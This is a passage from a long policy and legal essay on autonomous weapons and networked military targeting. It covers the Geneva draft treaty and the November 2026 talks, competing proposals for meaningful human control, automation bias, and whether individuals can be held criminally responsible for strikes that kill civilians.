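| Arrangement | Senior review under the directive? | Covered by the UN draft? |
|---|---|---|
| One drone finds, selects and attacks a launcher | Yes | Yes |
| A satellite program identifies the launcher, a planning program selects it and a gun fires automatically | Only if the Pentagon treats all three as one weapon system | Only if the three count as "integrated" |
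| The same three machines, but an officer approves each target in four seconds | No | Probably not, because the officer intervened |
| Drones patrol for a day after an officer approves attacks on any launcher | Yes, because "any launcher" is a type of target | Probably |

A government could defend the automatic gun by pointing out that it bought the three machines separately, for different purposes, and that none can do the whole job alone. Others could answer that the machines function as one weapon whenever they are connected, and the word "functionally" strengthens that answer. But the government could avoid the argument by adding an officer with an approval button, even if the officer has no time to check anything.

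Another January change made this gap more important. The chair moved the requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the draft's part on existing law to its part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. On its face, the requirement now applies only to systems that meet the definition. An officer's quick approval could take the network outside the definition, and nothing in the draft would then require that officer's judgement to be sound.

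Some participants in the January meeting also objected that the draft recommended legal reviews, testing and training but didn't require them. Another objection was that it would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and to prepare countermeasures. Some also wanted an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be simpler to apply than a test of human control, but it wouldn't cover attacks on objects, such as a launcher or a drilling rig that software had mistaken for one.

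These rules would also leave most of today's networked strikes unaffected. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A typical mission with one small drone still involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

### The Review Conference

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to consider what "could form the basis" of a future instrument (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted to finish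 the negotiations within a year.

The talks ran through the last night and failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November because all 128 members had to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, attributes the failure to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. Either country could have blocked the treaty alone.

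The conference instead told the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. The experts can continue until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should have legal force (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes an outcome well short of what most states wanted.

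The new mandate allows work on the text to continue, but any state that opposes a binding treaty can oppose it again in 2028. The Guardian pointed out that the convention's members have agreed on no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although they added rules in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere without a veto, as states did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules that way, but without the United States or Russia.

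### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States have both argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever the technology. A treaty that defines particular machines might soon be outdated and could ban weapons that would have spared civilians.

For networks, this argument is stronger than treaty supporters usually acknowledge. The law of war applies to an attack regardless of how many machines prepared it or whether a person pressed a button to approve it. Its duty to take precautions applied to the Minab strike in February 2026. The Geneva draft probably would not have applied even if it had been binding then, because people approved a target chosen in advance.

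But a general duty gives an approver little practical guidance. Two lawyers can agree that precautions must be feasible but disagree about whether to spend 20 seconds or 14 minutes on each target. States have also agreed on specific rules for mines and blinding lasers, even though existing law already applied to them. The proposed treaty's extra requirements would stop where a person approves the target, which is a bigger problem than its overlap with existing law.

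States have agreed on some standards for decision support, none of them legally binding. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It covers both weapons and software that helps commanders make decisions. It calls for training the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can guard against automation bias. This provision addresses the problem of hurried approvals more directly than anything in the January draft from Geneva.

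### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. According to the Chinese account quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This wording is broader and doesn't mention military decisions.

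President Biden and Xi made a clearer promise in November 2024, when the White House published their shared view that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers one decision, which very few people can make. "Military decisions" could mean anything from starting a war to confirming a label on a screen, and without a text nobody can tell which Trump and Xi meant.

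## Where could human control be placed?

If humans must always be involved in military decisions, someone must decide which humans and at what point. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners have proposed several answers. Most suit one kind of attack better than another, so it helps to test them all on the same two situations, modelled on the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike.

In the first case, a battery defends a base while friendly aircraft fly nearby. Its computer labels a track as an incoming missile, and the crew has 20 seconds before impact. The track is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. In the second, 20 staff have two weeks to prepare 1,000 strikes from a target database. One entry lists a building as part of an enemy base, although the building became a school years ago.

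### Approve each attack, or control the whole process?

The organisation Article 36 would keep a person in control of each individual attack. Its paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that people widely reject the idea of a machine using force without any human control.

Human control could be placed at each attack because circumstances change from one to the next. An officer who approves the destruction of a convoy at noon can't know that a bus will join it at one o'clock. A fresh decision can take the bus into account, and whoever makes it knows that people may die as a direct result.

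Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, calls this requirement a ban "in disguise", because it would outlaw missile defences that must fire before anyone could approve a shot. The meaning of "attack" is also unsettled. Lawyers can treat a whole coordinated operation as one attack, so a single approval might cover a day of strikes. If each impact counts as a separate attack, a single weapon that releases several warheads would need several approvals.

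The battery's crew could approve shots by hand, as Patriot crews do in semi-automatic mode. Twenty seconds might be enough to check the speed of one track, but with eight tracks the crew would have two and a half seconds for each. In the planned strike, someone with authority would approve the attack on the school, as someone did at Minab. Article 36 could fairly reply that an approver relying on a description that is ten years old lacks the information its proposal requires. Most of the protection would then come from giving the approver better information, and the proposal does not specify who should provide it.

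Ekelhof would look for control in the whole targeting process. In the ICRC post about the F-16 pilot, Ekelhof suggested that the right question may be how the military organisation ensures control over its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot has meaningful control. Rules that ignore the division of labour in targeting could even weaken existing law.

This approach places control at stages where people have time to exercise it. An analyst with a recent photograph could remove the school from the target list a week before anyone chose a weapon. In the battery's case, the staff who set the computer's criteria for identifying a missile and those who plan the jets' routes home can prevent the mistake before the crew's shift begins.

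Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, criticise a similar Dutch approach, which relies on commanders' decisions at the planning stage. They argue that it helps little with targets that appear unexpectedly, and that it could leave a weapon unrestrained among civilians after launch. This criticism applies less to Ekelhof's version, which includes the people who act during an attack. Minab is a bigger problem for her version, because analysts, reviewers and commanders had shared control over that entry for years, and each could assume that someone else had checked it.

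In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) recommends that governments specify each person's task in the process. That task might be to correct errors, stop the system in an emergency or deliberately slow a decision down. An analyst who must confirm a building's current use will probably look for different things from one who is only told to "review the target".

### Limits and certification

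People could also exercise control before activating a weapon, by restricting what it can do. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, starts from the fact that an autonomous weapon attacks when something in its surroundings triggers it. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

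They recommend reducing this uncertainty by limiting the weapon's target types, area, duration and effects. Capping the number of attacks is one way to limit effects. Users can also restrict the surroundings in which the weapon operates, for example to places without civilians, and can supervise it and intervene. Together, these measures should give users reasonable certainty about what an attack will do.

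The area a weapon can reach grows with the square of its range, and a larger area leaves more ground on which something unexpected could turn up. Bode examined loitering munitions with ranges from 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a 5-kilometre radius covers about 79 square kilometres, while one with a 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850, a hundred times as much.

Wood considers such limits a full form of human control. A person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of a room without approving each burst of heat. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration but can't distinguish them from heavy farm machinery. Its users could send it into farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. This works if the users know about the weapon's weakness and about local habits, since some farmers harvest at night. Users wouldn't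 guard against confusion with other machines, such as drilling rigs, if they had never thought about them.

Limits on automatic fire would help the battery a good deal. Its commander could restrict it to objects moving at a missile's speed from the enemy's direction, and require a person to confirm every shot after the first. On the Gettysburg, a pause after the first shot might have protected the second jet. But in an attack by eight missiles, the same rule would delay seven of the shots.

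Limits on the weapon give the school almost no protection. A cruise missile can attack one fixed building, once, at the planned time, and still kill children, because the mistake is in the target file. Planners trying to avoid civilian areas would probably consult the same database.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, prefers *certification*. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people under fire are poor at exercising last-minute control. Even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

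Cummings wants two checks before a weapon is used. A senior person should certify that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Tests should also show that the weapon identifies targets significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. In her view, the Tomahawk missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but in 2019 no weapon that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets did. Her judgement about machine learning may be out of date. She thinks armed forces will be obliged to use machines if they come to make fewer mistakes than people.

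The number of trials a weapon needs depends on the error rate testers have to demonstrate. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Suppose human crews misidentify one friendly aircraft in 1,000. To show that the weapon does better, testers would need about 3,000 flawless trials. To demonstrate the rate of one in 76,000 that made a "hostile" label reliable in the earlier example, they would need about 228,000, more than five times the number of sorties in the 2003 campaign. Simulations can supply that many trials, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate.

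Networks are even harder to certify. Ten sensors, five programs and four weapons can form 200 paths from detection to attack, and an update to one program changes 40 of them.

For the battery, certification could reveal that the computer mistakes descending jets for missiles, if testers fly enough jets past it. Certification would do less to protect the school. Cummings herself discusses the American bomb that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three journalists. The bomb worked as designed, but the CIA had provided the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, and reviewers missed the error. A certified missile would hit the school just as precisely, so the children's safety would depend on the senior person who certified the target. That person needs the same information as Article 36's approver.

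### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong aim for machines that can act on their own, because it assumes a kind of micromanagement. The paper proposes building on *mission command*, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army. A leader states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Officers already lead people this way because they can't supervise everyone, and someone in charge of hundreds of drones would have the same difficulty.

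The idea of setting the acceptable risk in advance could help the battery. Let *p* be the chance that a track is a missile, *M* the harm if a missile gets through and *F* the harm of shooting down a friend. Firing does less expected harm than waiting if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If letting a missile through is as bad as killing a friend, the crew should fire only when the track is more likely than not to be a missile. A missile label that is right 20 percent of the time would justify firing only if letting a missile through were more than four times as bad as killing a friend. This calculation leaves out the chance that the interceptor misses. Weighing the two harms is a commander's job, and a commander can do it calmly the day before.

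At Minab, commanders in effect set a risk threshold when they bypassed the warnings about old intelligence. If they had been required to write that threshold down, perhaps as a maximum age for the description of a target near houses, someone might have objected.

Mission command also depends on subordinates who recognise when an order no longer serves its purpose. A pilot sent to bomb a base might turn back after seeing a playground, but a missile will do so only if someone has programmed it to look for playgrounds. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. For now, the idea seems more useful for directing the people in a network than for directing its weapons.

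### Tracking and tracing

A force could adopt any of these arrangements and still have only nominal control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for real control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would hold fire if there were a decisive moral reason to. *Tracing* requires at least one person to understand the system and its likely effects, and to accept moral responsibility for it.

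*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains that both conditions draw on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood responds by comparing them to a thermostat. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to visit, the thermostat's owner has a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but an owner who forgets to adjust it still controls it. International law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons either.

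Wood is right about the weapon taken alone. Tracking is more useful as a test of the whole network, including its people, which is how Umbrello (2021) reads the theory in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*. The analyst's note about the Minab school was a decisive reason not to attack it, but the target entry stayed the same. Exercise organisers could test for this kind of failure by adding a note to one practice target's file stating that the building is now a school, and seeing whether the strike stops.

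Tracing is difficult in a network because different people hold different parts of the knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the necessary moral understanding to belong to "one or more relevant human persons", but they can hardly have meant that scattered parts are enough. The parts have to reach someone who can act on them. Otherwise Minab might meet the tracing condition, since an analyst knew about the school and commanders knew about the attack.

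Umbrello divides control into two levels. At the operational level, the military as an organisation constrains a weapon through planning, briefings and legal review. At the design level, engineers determine how the weapon responds to its surroundings. Umbrello argues that control requires both, and that a weapon constrained at both levels isn't "fully" autonomous in the way critics fear.

The two levels help to locate missing knowledge. Engineers may know that a program confuses rigs with launchers, while planners know that they are searching farmland. But identifying the two groups doesn't make them talk to each other. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report mainly on drone swarms in disaster relief, finds that many of the worst problems arise between levels. Officials turn a principle such as human control into a procedure, and designers turn the procedure into a prompt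 on a screen, which an operator can click without exercising any judgement.

Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues' Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework adds the institutions that govern the military and covers control before, during and after a weapon's use. They found that no independent institution monitors a weapon during its use, so reviewers can't confirm afterwards what happened. They propose translating abstract values into things a monitor can observe. "Protect civilians", for instance, could become a requirement that someone has confirmed within the past 90 days what a building is used for. Monitoring could show whether people had passed on what they knew, though it wouldn't supply the missing understanding.

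Tracing is achievable for the planned strikes. Suppose each target has one named person who must know why it is on the list, how old the evidence is and what the weapon will do. Twenty people working 12 hours a day for two weeks have 3,360 hours, or about 3.4 hours for each of 1,000 targets. That is enough time to compare satellite images and perhaps to ask another agency what a building is for.

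Nobody at the battery can gather the necessary information in 20 seconds, so only an officer who had already studied the radar's faults and the day's flight plans could satisfy the tracing condition. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) lists three ways such an officer can still fall short: ignorance of the system, too much trust in it, and ignorance of its surroundings. Preparation helps with the first two, but the officer still wouldn't know that this jet's transponder had just failed.

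### Rules that vary with the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one formula can suit every weapon. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | The machine's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | None in choosing the target | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses among them |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack |
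| L4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can stop it |
| L5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the goals beforehand, then has no further part |

The default would be L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules, based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. L3 could be enough for planned attacks on known military sites, because people have already chosen the targets. L4 might be acceptable for weapons such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which defend places or vehicles with people in them. Loitering, swarming or learned decision-making would justify stricter control because they make a weapon less predictable. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 altogether.

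This answers Wood's objection that control over each attack would outlaw missile defences, and it explains what was wrong with the Patriot arrangement in 2003. Patriot's purpose might have justified L4, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq. A rule that accounted for location would have required L3, at least against supposed anti-radiation missiles. Such a rule is hard to apply because conditions can change within an hour. On the Gettysburg, someone would have had to tighten the rules when the strike aircraft began flying back, but people there believed that all the jets had landed.

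The exception for planned targets is less convincing. It relaxes control because people made the important choices earlier, but at Minab the mistake came from those choices. Returning to L2 wouldn't help much, since a person picking from a list of database entries relies on the same entries. A better rule would allow L3 only if someone had recently checked the target against new evidence.

### Can people keep the judgement that control requires?

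All the proposals so far assume that people can exercise judgement in the right role. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts this, arguing in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) that AI-enabled weapons wear down the moral agency that control depends on.

Schwarz argues that people can take moral responsibility for killing only if they understand what they are doing, have time to consider it and make the decision their own. Working with a fast computer undermines all three. People fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which encourages automation bias, and they can't see how the machine reached its answer. Training and long experience might help, but frequent software updates can make that knowledge obsolete. As software and other people take over parts of the decision, each person also feels less of its moral weight.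 Schwarz fears a gradual "de-skilling of moral faculties", until killing becomes a choice from a menu.

This objection applies to the planned strike as well as the battery, because Schwarz includes systems in which a person still approves the attack. It also explains why adding another approver may achieve little. But her argument is largely theoretical, and she cites no study that follows targeting staff over several years. The experiments with cadets also give some reason for doubt, since human advisers swayed the cadets about as much as robots did. Moral de-skilling is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of it is due to AI.

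If Schwarz is right, an army might be unable to meet a requirement for meaningful control no matter how carefully it trained people. It could then comply only by not using such weapons. Schwarz doesn't go quite that far, since she thinks the legal concept can still secure a minimum of human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty that would require meaningful human control and ban weapons that operate without it.

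Bode's research gives a further reason for a firm prohibition. By one estimate, 89 states have air defence systems, many of which give operators only a couple of seconds to decide. Over decades of use, governments have come to accept this reduced control as adequate without openly choosing it. Exceptions to a prohibition, negotiated one at a time, could lower the accepted standard of control in the same way.

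Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite the moral argument that humans should make decisions about human life as a matter of dignity, however accurate the weapons are. Cummings would answer that an army that rejects a more accurate weapon lets more innocent people die. They disagree about whether it matters who makes a lethal decision, apart from how many people it kills, and better test results can't settle that.

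If a ban covered automatic defences, more real missiles would get past the battery. A ban on autonomous weapons would change nothing in the school case, because people approved the target. Schwarz's reasoning could support a wider ban on targeting software, but a treaty would have to distinguish a program that recommends targets from one that only sorts a list.

### What each placement can catch

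| Placement | Errors it can catch | Time and knowledge it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Late changes, and errors visible in the evidence | Seconds to hours, with evidence the software didn't use | The approver sees only a label, or targets arrive too fast |
| Control over the whole process | Old database entries and poor classification criteria | Days to months, and knowledge of what others rely on | Each person assumes that someone else has checked |
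| Limits on the weapon | Attacks on the wrong kind of object, outside the area, or too many in a row | Planning time, and knowledge of the weapon's weaknesses | The wrong target lies within the limits |
| Certification | Faults that appear in realistic tests | Months or years, and a good forecast of wartime conditions | The war differs from the tests, or the software changes |
| Human command | Actions that don't fit the commander's aim or accepted risk | A clear aim, and subordinates who can recognise exceptions | Software carries out an order that no longer makes sense |
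| Graduated rules | Too little supervision for the mission | Agreement beforehand, and someone to notice changes | Staff misjudge the mission or its surroundings |
| Prohibition | Any error by a banned weapon | No time during an attack, but a clear definition | It leaves out approved strikes, or removes a needed defence |

Many of these controls can be combined because they apply at different times. The battery could have a computer certified for use in crowded airspace, narrow limits on automatic fire, a risk threshold set by its commander and a crew able to stop a shot. The planned strike could have a named person responsible for each target, an approver who sees that person's evidence and a rule against relying on old target descriptions.

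Some of these options also conflict. An army can't require approval of every attack and also let a weapon choose targets within preset limits, unless it treats everything the weapon does as one attack. Mission command makes certification harder, because a machine with more freedom in how it pursues an aim is more difficult to test in advance. A ban on a type of weapon contradicts Cummings's view that armies should use such a weapon if it makes fewer mistakes than people.

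Even compatible measures draw on the same staff. If the 20 people preparing 1,000 strikes reserved their last two days for final approvals, each target would get about 2.9 hours of preparation and 29 minutes of final review. That might be worthwhile if the reviewers had new satellite images, but not if they only reread the file.

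## Can any individual be held responsible when many contributed?

When these controls fail and a strike kills civilians, an investigator may find that a dozen people each made a small mistake, and that no single mistake seems as serious as the deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for such a strike, and criminal courts would often have to acquit everyone involved.

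### A responsibility gap, or too many hands?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone ought to answer but no person fairly can, because the machine's behaviour was beyond their control or foresight. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that the programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, the officer who launched it couldn't predict its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) gives a legal version of the argument, in which nobody has the guilty state of mind that the crime requires, whether the weapon acts autonomously or a human relies on an algorithm.

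Responsibility can also be hard to assign when no machine is involved. When many officials each contribute a little to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Within this problem, the philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish cases where nobody is responsible for the outcome from cases of what they call fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it.

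Most of the strikes in earlier sections fit the idea of fragmented responsibility better than that of a responsibility gap. At Minab, for example, the people who left the error in place or bypassed the warnings could have acted differently, and no machine-learning system behaved unexpectedly. A responsibility gap is more likely where nobody could have known that a program would mislabel a particular building.

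In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) objects that responsibility for networked targeting is not "only" a problem of many hands, because people shape the software, which then shapes people's decisions. That is a good reason to blame an analyst less when software has already labelled the picture, and to look more closely at whoever designed the screen. But a misleading colleague can influence an analyst too, so the software's influence doesn't seem to require a new theory of responsibility.

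### The reply that people remain answerable

Many military ethicists think that the idea of a "responsibility gap" excuses people too easily. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of weapons, from artillery to guided missiles, that moved the people who use force further from those who suffer it. On this view, AI speeds up the trend but doesn't change the moral structure of war, because people still design the system, decide to field it, and order its use. Being unable to predict whom it would harm doesn't excuse them, just as it wouldn't excuse a farmer who let a bull loose in a crowded market.

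The farmer is to blame because the risk was unreasonable. But if an army fields a program that makes fewer mistakes than its analysts did, the risk may have been reasonable, and a resulting death could be an accident for which nobody deserves blame. Kevin Jon Heller, the law professor to whom Bo was replying, similarly argues that soldiers already kill civilians through honest mistakes and faulty missiles without committing a crime, so autonomous weapons are a special worry only if they cause more deaths for which nobody is held responsible than soldiers do. Bo replies that the present lack of accountability isn't inevitable, and that calling something a "mistake" can hide failures that an armed force could have fixed. Armed forces publish few statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so the two lack the figures to settle their disagreement.

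In Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist offers a practical way to test the excuses people give. An individual is morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Three common excuses then look weaker than they first seem:

- "Someone else would have approved it" can't be valid, because everyone who might have approved it could say the same, and nobody would be responsible.
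- "I didn't know" fails if the person should have expected that kind of mistake. The commanders who bypassed the warnings before Minab did not need to foresee a school, only that very old intelligence would contain errors of this sort.
- "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant, and one of them may still have been better than the others.

Thompson doesn't think this solves the whole problem, because even if everyone receives a fair share of blame, the shares can add up to much less than the harm.

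### The moral crumple zone

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and put nearly all the blame on one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which people blamed a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, according to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

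Bo cites similar findings from aviation, where people continued to hold the pilot responsible for accidents as airlines relied more on automatic systems to control their aircraft. The reprimand recommended for the Patriot tactical director, which Hawley thought unfair, may be a military example.

In a targeting network, the person nearest to the harm may be the officer who approved the target rather than the one who fired. That officer may have had only four seconds to decide, but the approval is recorded under their name. A rule that a human must approve every strike would therefore create someone to blame, whether or not that person had any control.

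Elish's idea is a warning about investigations and doesn't prove that the operator is innocent. A crew that can see children through a camera has a lot of control. Meanwhile, people inside the organisation may feel that nobody is at fault. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens in ordinary airstrikes. The specialist who estimated the casualties feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, while the commander trusted the information in the file. Everyone can then blame the deaths on flawed intelligence.

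### What the crime of attacking civilians requires

Moral blame comes in degrees, but a criminal court has to decide whether each accused person committed a defined crime. The most relevant crime is intentionally directing attacks against civilians, a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, so any trial of their personnel would more likely be in a national court, which may define the crime differently.

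Coco (2023) explains in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that the accused intended civilians to be its object. Article 30 of the statute adds a general requirement of intent and knowledge. Knowledge means awareness that a fact exists, or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

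Someone who honestly believes that a bus is an armoured vehicle doesn't know the target is civilian or intend to attack civilians. The mistake is a defence even if it is unreasonable. If it is absurd, judges may conclude that the accused is lying, but if they believe the accused, they must acquit. Mistaking one civilian for another is no defence, because the attacker still meant to hit a civilian.

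An operator affected by automation bias will usually have a good defence, because the more they trusted the machine, the less they knew about its error. Coco discusses a proposal to treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge, which would cover someone who realised that a target was very probably civilian but avoided checking so that they could deny knowing. No ICC judgment has adopted this reading. Judges have been willing to infer intent from the indiscriminate way someone attacked, but only if the accused was at least aware that civilians were in the area.

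A separate war crime covers attacks that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians near a military target. To be guilty, the attacker must have judged that the harm would be excessive and gone ahead, so carelessness isn't enough for this crime either.

The law of war sets a stricter standard than these crimes do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts should judge people by the information reasonably available to them when they planned, authorised or carried out an attack. An infantryman a few metres from a wounded enemy must therefore notice more than a pilot overhead. In a network, "reasonably available" could include a file that an officer could have opened with one click. An officer who didn't open it may have broken the law of war by failing to take a feasible precaution,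 without having committed a war crime.

### Whether recklessness is enough

A person is reckless if they recognise a serious risk and take it without justification. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a person who acted recklessly could be guilty of the crime of attacking civilians. The main case on this point concerned Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at people in Sarajevo. The trial judges held in 2003 that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts 'wilfully'", and the appeal judges agreed in 2006.

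The Rome Statute seems to require more. In a 2009 decision in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, ICC judges read Article 30 as requiring near certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court confirmed this approach in the later Katanga case and declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it.

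The reasoning behind the Galić judgment also has critics. Cox (2021), a former US Army legal adviser, points out in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* that the trial judges took their definition from a single source, a Red Cross commentary. For support, the commentary mainly cited another of its own passages, which concerned prisoners. Guards seldom have reason to use force against a prisoner, whereas soldiers choosing targets must use force while unsure of what is in front of them. Cox adds that the tribunal never really applied its recklessness standard to decide a targeting case.

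Cox is right that the judges gave thin reasons. The argument about the uncertainty of battle is weaker, since a court can consider that uncertainty when deciding whether a risk was justified. A commander who bombs an uncertain target because it may be about to fire a missile has a better justification than one who does so to meet a daily quota.

This disagreement could matter for Minab, where the UN mission found something worse than negligence, which sounds like recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal's approach could allow a charge on that basis against someone who knew how unreliable the entries were, but the ICC's reading of Article 30 probably would not.

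The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises a 2021 article in which Bo found that a lower standard, recklessness, would cover some people who knowingly accept a risk. But Bo also found that even this standard might not be met in most cases where humans and machines work together. To be reckless, a person has to notice the risk, and working with a machine can make it harder to notice.

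Large numbers of targets raise a further question. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets, knowing that about 5 percent of the labels are wrong:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 wrong targets

A commander who orders many strikes, each with 95 percent confidence that the target is military, can be almost certain that some will hit civilians or civilian buildings. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die "in the ordinary course of events". The defence would answer that the crime depends on the intended object of each attack, and that the commander meant to hit a military target every time. The defence probably has the better argument under the present wording. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so courts had not yet had to decide between these arguments.

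### How the law connects several people to one crime

Criminal law has ways to convict people who never fired a weapon, but most of them depend on someone having a guilty mind.

*Joint perpetration* applies when people carry out a common criminal plan and each makes an essential contribution. A targeting staff has a common plan, but a plan to destroy an ammunition store isn't criminal, even if the building turns out to be something else. The Yugoslavia tribunal had a broader version, joint criminal enterprise, under which a member could sometimes be guilty of another member's crime outside the plan, if that crime was foreseeable and he willingly took the risk. Cox notes that the members must still have agreed on some crime first.

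*Aiding and abetting* covers people who help someone else commit a crime. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. If the attacker made an honest mistake, the helper has not aided a crime.

Someone can also commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one. An analyst who deliberately labels a family home as a headquarters could be guilty even if everyone later in the process believed the label. This is the main exception to the pattern, but prosecutors would still have to show that the analyst had intent and controlled the crime. Control is harder to show if three other people could have stopped the strike.

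*Command responsibility* looks more promising because it doesn't always require intent from the commander. According to Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), there must be a superior and a subordinate, and the superior must have known or had reason to know about the subordinate's crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For military commanders, the Rome Statute uses the words "should have known", which can cover carelessness. It also requires a causal link between the crimes and the commander's failure to exercise control.

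Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Spadaro argues that the subordinate must have committed it in full, including its mental element. If an operator trusted the software and honestly misidentified the target, the operator committed no crime, so the commander is not responsible for one. A careless commander can therefore be guilty when the staff act deliberately, but not when the staff are careless too.

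Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias try to avoid this result in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020). They consider the commander guilty of failing in a personal duty, not of the subordinate's crime. In their view, a prohibited act must have taken place, but no one needs to have committed it with a guilty mind. An autonomous weapon could therefore count as the subordinate if it is sufficiently controlled.

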